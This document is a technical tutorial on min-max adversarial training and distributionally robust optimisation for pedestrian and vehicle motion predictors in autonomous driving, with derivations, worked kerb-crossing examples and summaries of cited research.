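# Min-max training of motion predictors for autonomous driving and robot navigation

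## How forecasts guide a robot, and where an adversary can enter

Motion prediction forecasts where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds, given where they have just been. A self-driving car needs these forecasts because at 50 km/h it covers about 14 metres every second, and it cannot wait until a pedestrian is in the road to start braking. A model called the predictor makes the forecasts. A second component, the planner, uses them to choose the motion of the ego vehicle, which is the car or robot under its control.

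A wrong forecast can lead the planner into a collision. Some remedies train the predictor, or run the planner, against an adversary, a real or imagined opponent that searches within stated limits for whatever does the most harm. Training or planning then becomes a min-max problem, with the predictor or planner working to reduce some cost and the adversary working to increase it.

### From observed history to action

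Take a car that drives down a city street towards a pedestrian standing at the kerb. Cameras and lidar (laser scanners that measure distance) locate the pedestrian several times a second, and tracking software joins the positions into a history. Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, write the last $H$ observed states of everyone in the scene as $X = (X^{-H+1}, \dots, X^0)$ and the next $T$ states as $Y = (Y^1, \dots, Y^T)$. The predictor is a function $M_\theta$ that turns the first into an estimate of the second:

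$$\hat{Y} = M_\theta(X).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. Many predictors output several futures with a probability for each, because the same history can lead to different actions. For example, a person standing half-turned to the road may wait or step out.

The planner then compares candidate plans, such as keeping speed, slowing down and stopping. For each plan $\pi$ and each possible future $y$, it computes a cost $J^\pi(y)$, in the notation of *RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022). The cost is high if the car would hit the pedestrian, and it can include smaller terms for delay or harsh braking. The planner picks the plan with the lowest combined cost across the possible futures. The car then moves, and the pedestrian may react, for example by stepping out because the car slowed. The sensors record the new scene and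 the cycle starts again.

Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that newer end-to-end models blur these stages by mapping sensor data directly to actions, though the robot must still perform each function in some form. But many developers keep the predictor and planner apart because separate modules are easier to maintain, debug and interpret.

A common way to build the planner is model predictive control (MPC), which the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes as a repeating cycle. The planner starts from its current estimate of the ego vehicle's state $x_0$ and a model $f$ of how the vehicle responds to controls such as braking. It then looks for the sequence of controls $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that solves

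$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} c(x_i, u_i, \hat{Y}^i) + c_N(x_N, \hat{Y}^N) \quad \text{with} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i),$$

where $c$ is the cost of one step, $c_N$ the cost of the final state, and $\hat{Y}^0$ the scene as observed now. The vehicle applies only $u_0$. It then measures again, shifts the horizon forward by one step and solves the problem afresh. In the kerb scene the planner might lay out six seconds of driving, use the first tenth of a second, and look again. A forecasting error is therefore not final. It does its damage if it lasts beyond the moment at which braking would still have been enough.

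### Why a low average error can hide a dangerous predictor

Researchers usually score a predictor by its average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between predicted and true positions:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{Y}^t - Y^t \rVert .$$

The final displacement error (FDE) uses only the last position, and the miss rate is the share of forecasts whose endpoint is further from the truth than a set threshold. For predictors that output several futures, minADE counts only the one closest to the truth. This makes it lenient as a safety measure, because it doesn't account for the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened.

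Training lowers an average of this kind over a large set of recordings. Suppose the pedestrian steps out in one recording in a thousand, and a predictor that always forecasts waiting is wrong by three metres in that one. The mistake adds three millimetres to the average error. Reducing the error by one centimetre in each of the other 999 recordings would lower the average by more than three times that amount.

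Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, show that rarity also makes the training signal noisy. At each training step, a neural network's parameters are changed in a direction given by the gradient of its loss, which is estimated from a batch of examples. If only rare events of probability $10^{-r}$ carry useful information, the variance of that estimate is at least $10^r$ times that of an estimate which discards the ordinary examples. The result assumes that the gradients from ordinary examples cancel out on average and that the size of the gradient does not depend on whether an event is rare. Liu and Feng do not expect either assumption to hold exactly, but the practical difficulty remains without them, because most batches contain no pedestrian who steps out.

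Measured errors show this gap. In *SAIL*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026) ranked each predictor's forecasts by error on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving. MTR, a strong neural predictor, had a minADE of 1.15 metres over all cases and 7.84 metres over its own worst 1%. Any predictor does worse on cases selected for its own failures, so only the size of the gap is informative. The paper's own predictor, also called SAIL and designed for rare cases, had an error of 6.84 metres over its own worst 1%, though its overall error was slightly higher than MTR's.

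Rao and colleagues also compared the 5% of cases that were hardest to predict with the 5% that had the highest collision risk, measured by how soon the vehicles would meet. Of all the cases in either group, 1.4% were in both. Extra training on the hardest 5% would therefore have missed about 97% of the riskiest cases. The same problem could affect any adversary designed to raise error in metres.

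The direction of an error also matters. If the predictor places the pedestrian a metre too far back on the pavement, the car may fail to brake, whereas placing them a metre too far along the kerb changes nothing. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, measured this in a small simulation of two vehicles meeting head-on. They compared two wrong forecasts with the same ADE (0.075) and FDE (0.15). The sensitivity of the planning cost was 0.90 for the forecast that veered into the ego vehicle's path and 0.21 for the one that veered away.

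One constructed encounter proves only that such cases exist. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) tested 9,059 scenarios from real traffic and found only a weak relation between a predictor's ADE and how well the car drove. Its driving score combines safety with comfort and travel time, so the result does not isolate collisions. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that, for one of its two planners, larger prediction errors on recordings went with better driving.

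### Summing up an uncertain cost

Even a perfect forecast leaves the planner with a choice, because it must reduce many possible costs to one number per plan. The expected cost weights each outcome by its probability $p$, and the worst-case cost looks only at the most expensive outcome in a permitted set $\mathcal{Y}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[J^\pi(Y)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sup_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} J^\pi(y).$$

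Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, find fault with both. Few passengers would be reassured to hear that on average the car does not crash, while a car that must never crash "would never leave the garage". Conditional value at risk (CVaR) sits between the two. It is the average cost over the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes, and Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, define it as

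$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(C) = \inf_{z} \; \mathbb{E}\!\left[ z + \frac{\max(0,\, C - z)}{\beta} \right],$$

where $C$ is the uncertain cost. The number $z$ acts as a threshold, and the minimisation moves it to the edge of the worst fraction $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ the formula gives the expected cost, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. (Nishimura and colleagues use $\sigma = 1 - \beta$ instead, so their 0.95 means the worst 5%.)

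Invented numbers for the kerb scene show how much the choice matters. Let the pedestrian step out with probability 2%.

| Plan | Cost if the pedestrian waits | Cost if the pedestrian steps out | Expected cost | Worst-case cost | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 20 |
| Slow down | 3 | 20 | 3.34 | 20 | 6.4 |
| Stop | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A planner that minimises expected cost keeps its speed, one that minimises the worst case stops, and one that minimises CVaR slows down. An engineer could also get the cautious result from expected cost by setting the cost of a collision to 1,000 instead of 100. Majumdar and Pavone warn that this easily turns into "cost function hacking", and that carelessly shaping the cost can make a robot behave irrationally.

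### Games, min-max training and distributionally robust optimisation

The worst-case column already contains an opponent, since somebody or something picks the pedestrian's most harmful move. Game theory makes the opponent explicit. In a two-player zero-sum game one player chooses $a$, the other chooses $b$, and whatever one of them loses the other gains:

$$J_2(a, b) = -J_1(a, b).$$

A single cost function therefore describes the whole game, with one player pushing it down and the other pushing it up.

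Min-max training applies this to a model's parameters. In a typical version the adversary may shift the recorded history $X$ by a perturbation $\delta$ no larger than $\varepsilon$, and the predictor minimises the loss $L$ that results:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(M_\theta(X + \delta),\, Y\big) \Big].$$

Training alternates between the adversary and the forecaster. For each recorded example, the computer adjusts $\delta$ for a few steps to make the forecast worse, then changes $\theta$ slightly to improve the forecast on the altered history. *Robust Forecasting for Robotic Control* (Agarwal, Fridovich-Keil and Chinchali, 2022) includes the planner's extra cost in what the adversary maximises, so harm is no longer measured only by forecast error in metres.

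Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) places the doubt elsewhere, in the probabilities. The 2% in the kerb scene is an estimate, and if the true figure were 10%, keeping speed would have an expected cost of 10 instead of 2. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study problems of the form

$$\min_x \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}\big[\ell(x, Z)\big],$$

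where $x$ is the decision, $Z$ the uncertain quantity, $\ell$ the loss, and $\mathcal{A}$ the ambiguity set, the collection of probability distributions $Q$ that the decision must withstand. In machine learning $x$ can be the parameters of a model, and under some conditions DRO and min-max training are the same problem.

Suppose the ambiguity set allows any probability of stepping out up to 20%. The worst distribution uses the full 20%, which gives the three plans expected costs of 20, 6.4 and 10. These match the CVaR column of the table because CVaR always equals the worst expected cost over a particular ambiguity set, which here lets each outcome's probability grow at most tenfold. No distribution in that set gives weight to an outcome the forecast rules out, so if the predictor puts the probability of stepping out at exactly zero, CVaR ignores that outcome for every choice of $\beta$.

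### Four places where an adversary can act

An adversary can alter the observed history that the predictor receives, for instance by moving the pedestrian's last few positions by some centimetres. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a way to do this, in which objects placed near the road disturb the lidar readings so that the car predicts a wrong path for a nearby road user. Its tests included a real car. Most researchers who train against altered histories have a broader purpose, however. Agarwal and colleagues call their adversary hypothetical and use it to stand in for sensor noise, outliers and behaviour missing from the data. Hagenus and colleagues note that such training often raises the error on unaltered inputs (the clean error) while it lowers the error on inputs that an adversary has altered (the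 robust error).

An adversary can control the pedestrian's **future behaviour**. It leaves the observed history unchanged and chooses what the pedestrian does next from a permitted set, such as every path reachable at walking speed. In planning research, this adversary usually exists only in the planner's calculation, and the actual pedestrian has no hostile intent, although people can step out on purpose or brake to provoke the car behind. The permitted set determines how cautiously the car drives. If the set includes a sudden sprint, the car must crawl past every kerb where someone is standing.

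**The policy of simulated traffic.** A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. In a simulator, other road users can learn by trial and error a policy that creates difficult situations for the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle can train against them. Liu and Feng describe such learned traffic as a tool for safety testing. This opponent reacts to the ego vehicle throughout an encounter, whereas a worst-case future may be a single fixed path. It is used only in training or testing, and its behaviour needs limits, or it may just learn to ram the ego vehicle.

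An adversary can change the probabilities of outcomes without altering the sensor data or the pedestrians' behaviour. For example, it might raise the chance that a pedestrian steps into the road from 2% to 20%. This lets the planner allow for errors in its forecast, rather than modelling an attack that someone could carry out on the street. Nishimura and colleagues build this pessimism into the predictor, which is designed to overstate the probability of dangerous futures. A planner that minimises expected cost then becomes more careful without modification.

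Some motion predictors use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which also solves a min-max problem but has a different opponent from those above. In a GAN, a generator produces artificial future paths and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from recorded ones. The discriminator penalises paths that look unreal, whether or not they would hurt anyone. A generator whose paths were indistinguishable from recorded ones would have the pedestrian step out exactly as often as in the recordings, so the dangerous case would remain just as rare.

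### What proofs, recordings and closed-loop tests can establish

A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases nobody has recorded. For example, it can guarantee that a given planner stops in time if the pedestrian never moves faster than two metres per second and the brakes perform as modelled. It cannot guarantee that pedestrians stay within that limit, and Liu and Feng argue that rare events make such assumptions very hard to check. A proof about one planner also does not extend to the whole vehicle. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck, where someone would have to define whether this was correct before anyone could prove the car correct.

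Tests on recordings use real human behaviour and let researchers compare predictors on identical scenes. They can measure clean error, and robust error under the attacks tried. A stronger attack might cause a larger error, so the measured robust error is only a lower bound on the true worst case. Recorded pedestrians also can't react to changes in how the car drives, so these tests don't show whether a better forecast would prevent injuries. It may not, for example where the planner would have braked anyway.

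In a closed-loop test, the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next, so researchers can count collisions and delays. These tests are almost always run in simulation, and the counts apply only to the simulated pedestrians and the planner used. The 2018 work on rare-event simulation accordingly estimates the probability of failure under a stated distribution of traffic, which is a more modest goal than showing that the system is correct. Small probabilities take many runs to estimate precisely. After a thousand simulated encounters without a crash, a true crash rate of three in a thousand is still consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level.

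## Theory: when training against an adversary is distributionally robust optimisation

When min-max training coincides with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a predictor trained on perturbed data has DRO's guarantees. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) worked out the conditions for this in neural networks in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*.

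### From a ball of distributions to single examples

Let $z_0$ be a recorded example, such as a pedestrian's history and what the pedestrian did next, and let $\hat P$ be the distribution that gives each of the $n$ recorded examples weight $1/n$. The loss $\ell(\theta; z)$ measures how badly a predictor with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$. It can be a forecast error or include the planner's extra cost, as in the game Agarwal and colleagues set up between a forecaster and an adversary. The adversary incurs a penalty $c(z, z_0)$ for changing $z_0$ into $z$, which is zero if it leaves $z_0$ unchanged.

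The Wasserstein distance between the adversary's distribution $Q$ and the data is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other:

$$W_c(Q, \hat P) = \inf_{M} \; \mathbb{E}_{(Z, Z_0) \sim M}\big[c(Z, Z_0)\big].$$

Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand. The transport plan $M$ specifies how much sand to move from each starting point $Z_0$ to each destination $Z$ to reshape one pile into the other.

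DRO requires finding the worst expected loss over all distributions $Q$ within a radius $\rho$ of the data. Searching over $Q$ directly would involve infinitely many unknowns, so the derivation replaces that search with a separate one for each recorded example.

It begins by swapping the limit $\rho$ for a price $\gamma \ge 0$ per unit of transport. The adversary pays $\gamma$ for each unit above the limit and gets $\gamma$ back for each unit it leaves unspent:

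$$\sup_{Q:\, W_c(Q, \hat P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)] \;=\; \sup_Q \, \inf_{\gamma \ge 0} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)] - \gamma W_c(Q, \hat P) + \gamma \rho \Big\}.$$

The two sides are equal because a large enough multiplier makes the value arbitrarily low for any $Q$ outside the ball, while for any $Q$ inside the ball the value is lowest when the multiplier is zero.

The next step exchanges the order of $\sup$ and $\inf$. In general this can raise the value, but here convex duality makes the two orders equal because the expected loss is linear in $Q$, the distance is convex in $Q$, and the unaltered data lie strictly inside the ball.

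Now insert the definition of $W_c$. The minus sign in front of it turns the search for the cheapest transport plan into a search for the plan that suits the adversary best, so the adversary chooses $Q$ and $M$ together. The inner problem becomes

$$\sup_M \; \mathbb{E}_M\big[\ell(\theta; Z) - \gamma\, c(Z, Z_0)\big],$$

where the starting points in $M$ must still follow $\hat P$ but the destinations are free. Nothing links one example to another any more. The bracket can never exceed its highest value over $z$ for the given $z_0$, and the adversary reaches that value, or comes as close as it likes, by sending all the weight of $z_0$ to the best $z$. This gives

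$$\sup_{Q:\, W_c(Q, \hat P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)] \;=\; \inf_{\gamma \ge 0} \Big\{ \gamma \rho + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[\phi_\gamma(\theta; Z_0)\big] \Big\}, \qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_z \big\{ \ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0) \big\}.$$

Sinha and colleagues proved this for continuous losses and costs. In *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, Gao and Kleywegt (2016) proved a more general version, in which the reference distribution need not be a finite set of recordings.

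A very simple predictor lets us check the formula by hand. Suppose it draws a line through a pedestrian's last two positions, half a second apart, and extends it three seconds ahead. Shifting the last position by $\delta$ metres then shifts the forecast by $7\delta$. If the forecast is already off by $e$ metres in that direction, the squared error becomes $(e + 7\delta)^2$. Let the adversary pay $c = \delta^2/2$. For any price above 98 its best shift is $\delta = 14e/(\gamma - 98)$, which gives

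$$\phi_\gamma = \frac{e^2\,\gamma}{\gamma - 98}.$$

Adding $\gamma\rho$ and minimising over $\gamma$ gives $(e + 7\sqrt{2\rho})^2$, the squared error after a shift of $\sqrt{2\rho}$, which is the largest shift that $\rho$ allows. With $e = 1$ and $\rho = 0.005$, the minimum is at $\gamma = 238$, the shift is 10 centimetres, and the squared error rises from 1 to 2.89.

### Squared penalties and hard limits

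Suppose a training program looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises the loss minus a squared penalty, $\ell(\theta; z_0 + \delta) - \gamma \lVert\delta\rVert^2$. Its maximum is $\phi_\gamma$ with the cost $c(z, z_0) = \lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2$. By the same derivation with $\gamma$ fixed, training on the average of these maxima solves

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)] - \gamma W_c(Q, \hat P) \Big\}.$$

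This is the Lagrangian form of DRO, in which the adversary may move any distance from the data but is penalised for that distance. A program can have this form even if its author never thought about distributions.

The alternative is a hard limit, which allows each example a perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ and charges nothing for it. It corresponds to a ball in the ∞-Wasserstein distance. This distance looks only at the longest move in a transport plan, and it ignores how much probability makes that move. If $Q$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the data, some plan moves nothing further than $\varepsilon$, so no example can contribute more than its worst loss within that range. The adversary can also reach this bound for every example at once. Therefore

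$$\sup_{Q:\, W_\infty(Q, \hat P) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\sup_{\lVert z - Z_0 \rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta; z)\Big].$$

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses this identity for image classifiers. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) cites six earlier papers for it.

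Limiting the average distance an adversary can move examples makes it stronger than applying the same limit to each example, because it can move some less and others further. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2021) studies this for classifiers, where the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The adversary starts with the examples that need to move least to be misclassified, and continues until the average distance reaches the limit.

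The same reasoning applies if the "mistake" is a crash. Suppose a thousand recorded encounters contain no crash, but the nearest miss would have been a crash if the pedestrian had stood half a metre closer. An adversary with an average budget of half a millimetre per encounter can move that pedestrian the full half metre and cause a crash, but an adversary limited to half a millimetre in each encounter cannot.

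Ho-Nguyen and Wright found that, for larger budgets, the best classifier maximises the average distance to misclassification over the fraction of examples closest to being misclassified. This is conditional value at risk (CVaR) applied to that distance.

### The training algorithm and its smoothness condition

Sinha and colleagues train a model by repeating three steps:

1. Draw a recorded example $z_0$.
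2. Starting at $z_0$, follow the gradient of $\ell(\theta; z) - \gamma c(z, z_0)$ uphill in $z$ (for 15 steps in their experiments) to reach an altered example $\hat z$.
3. Hold $\hat z$ fixed and move $\theta$ a small step in the direction that lowers $\ell(\theta; \hat z)$.

The gradient of $\phi_\gamma$ with respect to $\theta$ equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the best perturbation $\hat z$, with $\hat z$ held fixed. Although $\hat z$ depends on $\theta$, it maximises a smooth objective, so a small change in $\hat z$ doesn't change the objective's value to first order. The whole procedure took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

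The argument needs a hill with a single top that the search can find. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit that $z$ moves, and the cost curves upwards at least as fast as $\lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2/2$. Writing $f(z) = \ell(\theta; z) - \gamma c(z, z_0)$, Sinha and colleagues show that

$$f(z') \;\le\; f(z) + \big\langle \nabla f(z),\, z' - z \big\rangle + \frac{L - \gamma}{2}\, \lVert z' - z \rVert^2 .$$

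If $\gamma \ge L$, the last term is never positive, so $f$ is concave and any local maximum the search finds is a global maximum. If $\gamma > L$, there is only one maximum.

For the straight-line predictor, $L$ is 98. With an initial error of one metre, a penalty weight of 196 produces a shift of 14 centimetres, and a weight of 99 produces a shift of 14 metres. At 98 or below there is no best shift, because the adversary always gains by shifting further. The condition therefore restricts the theory to fairly large penalty weights, and hence to fairly small perturbations.

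Under this condition, and if the loss is also smooth in $\theta$, training approaches a point where the gradient of the robust loss is zero. The average squared gradient shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, as in ordinary training. An imprecise inner search leaves an error that further training does not remove. As usual with neural networks, the final parameters may not be the best possible.

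Many neural networks fail the condition because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and set all others to zero. The gradient jumps at zero, so no finite $L$ exists. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation inside a box is NP-hard for some ReLU networks, which means that no known algorithm solves all such problems in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

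This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained predictor may be easier. Even so, gradient search on a ReLU predictor is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth alternatives such as exponential linear units, which lack the ReLU's kink.

Smooth units alone don't make the inner problem strongly concave, because $\gamma$ must also be large enough. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Sinha and colleagues found that the problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images at their first choice of $\gamma$. When they halved $\gamma$, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images. They describe their method as a heuristic when $\gamma$ is this small, and against large attacks it did worse than other methods trained with a hard limit on the change to each pixel.

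### What the certificate covers

The duality formula takes the lowest value over all prices, so any one price gives an upper bound on the worst expected loss. Sinha and colleagues extend the bound from the recordings to the unknown distribution $P_0$ that produced them. For a bounded loss and independent examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$,

$$\sup_{Q:\, W_c(Q, P_0) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta; z_i) + \epsilon_n(t).$$

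The bound holds for all parameters, radii and prices at once. Apart from the sampling term $\epsilon_n(t)$, it is tight at the average cost the adversary actually paid,

$$\hat\rho_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n c(\hat z_i, z_i),$$

which anyone can compute after training.

The sampling term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ but grows with the model's complexity. Sinha and colleagues warn that it may be too large where security is critical, and they leave it out of their plots. Computing the bound on a fixed test set avoids this term, but the guarantee then covers only distributions close to that test set.

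For a motion predictor, the certificate would bound the average forecast error over a distribution of scenes, not the error in any particular scene. Overlapping stretches of a single drive are also not independent examples. If the inner search stops short of the true maximum, the computed $\phi_\gamma$ is too low and the bound may be false.

Sinha and colleagues also trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, with an adversary that perturbed the next state during training. Each episode ended when the pole fell too far or after 400 steps. With the pole at half its length, an ordinary controller lasted 245 steps on average and the adversarially trained one lasted the full 400. With gravity five times as strong, the averages were 190 and 399. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small simulation, and the certificate doesn't cover them because the tests changed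 the physics of the system.

### Adversaries that change only the probabilities

A Wasserstein adversary changes the examples themselves, while other adversaries keep the possible outcomes fixed and change only their probabilities. Let $p_i$ be the predicted probability of outcome $i$, $q_i$ the probability the adversary assigns to it, and $C_i$ the cost of a plan if that outcome occurs.

Suppose the adversary pays $\tau$ times the KL divergence, $\text{KL}(q, p) = \sum_i q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$. Define

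$$q_i^* = \frac{p_i\, e^{C_i/\tau}}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_j p_j\, e^{C_j/\tau}.$$

Rearranging the definition gives $C_i = \tau \log(q_i^*/p_i) + \tau \log S$, and putting this into the adversary's objective gives

$$\sum_i q_i C_i - \tau\, \text{KL}(q, p) \;=\; \tau \log S - \tau\, \text{KL}(q, q^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The adversary's best choice is therefore $q = q^*$, which multiplies each probability by $e^{C_i/\tau}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The plan's value is then $\tau \log S$. Nishimura and colleagues list the same expression as the entropic risk, with $\sigma = 1/\tau$. This value approaches the expected cost as $\tau$ grows, and the highest cost among possible outcomes as $\tau$ shrinks to zero.

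The adversary behind CVaR pays nothing but may raise each probability to at most $p_i/\beta$ (tenfold in the earlier kerb example). To see why this cap gives the formula for CVaR, take any number $z$ and write

$$\sum_i q_i C_i \;=\; z + \sum_i q_i (C_i - z) \;\le\; z + \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_i p_i \max(0,\, C_i - z).$$

CVaR is defined as the minimum of the right-hand side over $z$. The adversary attains this minimum by assigning the highest-cost outcomes as much probability as their caps allow, starting with the worst, until the total reaches one. The result is the average cost over the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes.

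Group DRO changes the weights of whole groups of data, which someone must have labelled beforehand. For a motion predictor the groups could be cities, or day and night. With $L_g(\theta)$ as the average loss in group $g$, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g\, L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

For fixed $\theta$, the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, but training usually shifts the weight there gradually. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$ in every round, where $\eta$ is a step size, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If night driving makes up 10% of the data and has a loss of 3, while day driving has a loss of 1, one round with $\eta = 0.5$ raises the weight on night driving from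 10% to 23%.

The average within a group can still hide a rare event. Konti and colleagues partly address this by using a Wasserstein adversary inside each group, based on a duality result from Sinha and colleagues. They tested the combination on financial data.

### A pedestrian who waits, walks or runs

The kerb scene, with a third possible outcome and new invented costs, shows how differently these adversaries behave.

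| Outcome | Probability | Cost of keeping speed | Cost of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | 0.90 | 0 | 5 |
| Pedestrian walks into the road | 0.08 | 10 | 5 |
| Pedestrian runs into the road | 0.02 | 100 | 20 |

| How the planner sums up the cost | Keeping speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 28 | 8 |
| KL penalty, $\tau = 50$ | 6.79 | 5.35 |
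| Worst case | 100 | 20 |

Keeping speed has the lower expected cost, but braking is better on the other three measures. The CVaR result depends on the tail size $\beta$. When $\beta$ is at least 0.1, the CVaR is $2.8/\beta$ for keeping speed and $5 + 0.3/\beta$ for braking. The two are equal at $\beta = 0.5$, so braking has the lower CVaR whenever the planner averages over less than the worst half of outcomes.

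With the KL penalty, the switch comes at a $\tau$ of about 66. At $\tau = 50$, the adversary raises the probability of running from 2% to 12.9% if the car keeps its speed, but only to 2.7% if the car brakes. The adversary chooses the worst distribution for each plan separately, so there is no single pessimistic forecast.

Suppose nobody ran during data collection, so the recorded probabilities are 0.92 for waiting and 0.08 for walking. Running has $p_i = 0$, so its weight is still zero after multiplying by $e^{100/\tau}$, and its cap in CVaR, $0/\beta$, is also zero. Group weights can't give running any weight either, because no group contains a runner. Reweighting can therefore raise the expected loss of a car that keeps its speed to at most 10, although a real runner would still cause a loss of 100.

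A reweighting adversary can still make the planner brake, but only by greatly exaggerating the chance of walking. With the KL penalty, the planner now brakes only when $\tau$ is below about 2, and with CVaR only when the tail is below 16%. At the old setting of $\tau = 50$, keeping speed has a value of 0.88 against 5 for braking, so the planner is much less cautious than before even though its settings have not changed.

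A Wasserstein adversary can bring the runner back. Place waiting, walking and running at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, so that it costs 1 to turn walking into running and 2 to turn waiting into running. If the car keeps its speed, the first change adds 90 to the cost per unit of transport and the second adds 50. The adversary starts with the walkers. Against braking, the same changes add 15 and 7.5 per unit. Up to a radius of 0.08, where the walkers run out, the worst expected costs are

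$$\text{keeping speed: } 0.8 + 90\rho, \qquad \text{braking: } 5 + 15\rho.$$

The lines cross at $\rho = 4.2/75 = 0.056$, and above that radius braking wins. The duality formula agrees. For keeping speed it reads

$$\inf_{\gamma \ge 0} \Big\{ \gamma\rho + 0.92 \max(0,\, 10 - \gamma,\, 100 - 2\gamma) + 0.08 \max(10,\, 100 - \gamma) \Big\},$$

and for $\rho$ between 0 and 0.08 the lowest value comes at $\gamma = 90$, where it equals $0.8 + 90\rho$.

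At the crossing point, the adversary has turned 5.6 of the 8 percentage points of walking into running. If these were eight recordings out of a hundred, it would convert five of them completely and 60% of a sixth. More generally, Gao and Kleywegt proved that whenever a worst-case distribution exists for a finite set of recordings, there is one that splits at most one recording between two destinations and either moves each of the others whole or leaves it in place.

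KL divergence ignores how close outcomes are to each other, because it only compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. Gao and Kleywegt illustrate this with the brightness histogram of a photograph. They compared a low-contrast copy with the true image and with a version too dark to make out. The dark version was closer to the copy by KL divergence (2.33 against 5.05 for the true image), but the true image was closer by Wasserstein distance (30.7 against 84.0). Any KL ball around the copy that includes the true image must therefore also include the dark one.

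Swapping the two arguments of the KL divergence lets the adversary add unseen outcomes, but the penalty does not depend on how extreme those outcomes are. At equal probability, a pedestrian who breaks into a run adds as much to the divergence as one who appears from nowhere in front of the car.

The Wasserstein ball depends on choices that don't come from the data. An engineer has to include running among the possible outcomes, assign it a loss, and decide how far it is from walking. Doubling all the distances would double the switching radius to 0.112.

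### Where the equivalence fails

Some training schemes replace the separate search for each example with one adversary network, which takes any example as input and outputs a perturbation. This is faster once the network is trained, but it can't produce a stronger adversary. Sinha and colleagues prove that the best possible map from examples to perturbations does exactly as well as the best perturbation of each example, and a network of fixed size can represent only some maps.

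For instance, suppose the straight-line predictor from before has forecast errors of $+1$ and $-1$ metre on two examples, and each shift is limited to 10 centimetres. Searching for the worst shift separately for each example raises the average squared error from 1 to 2.89. An adversary network so simple that it must apply the same shift to both raises it only to 1.49. A larger network can come closer to 2.89 but never exceed it. The loss measured with a network adversary may therefore be well below the worst case in the ball.

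Training on altered histories usually leaves the recorded future, the label, untouched. Formally, this gives any change of label an infinite cost:

$$c\big((x, y), (x', y')\big) = c_x(x, x') + \infty \cdot \mathbf{1}\{y \ne y'\}.$$

The duality result still holds, but the ball is much smaller because every distribution in it contains the same futures in the same proportions as the data. If nobody ran in the recordings, nobody runs in any distribution the adversary can choose, however far it moves the histories. The Wasserstein adversary in the pedestrian example could add the runner back to the distribution only because it moved futures. Planners with ambiguity sets over future motion also vary the futures.

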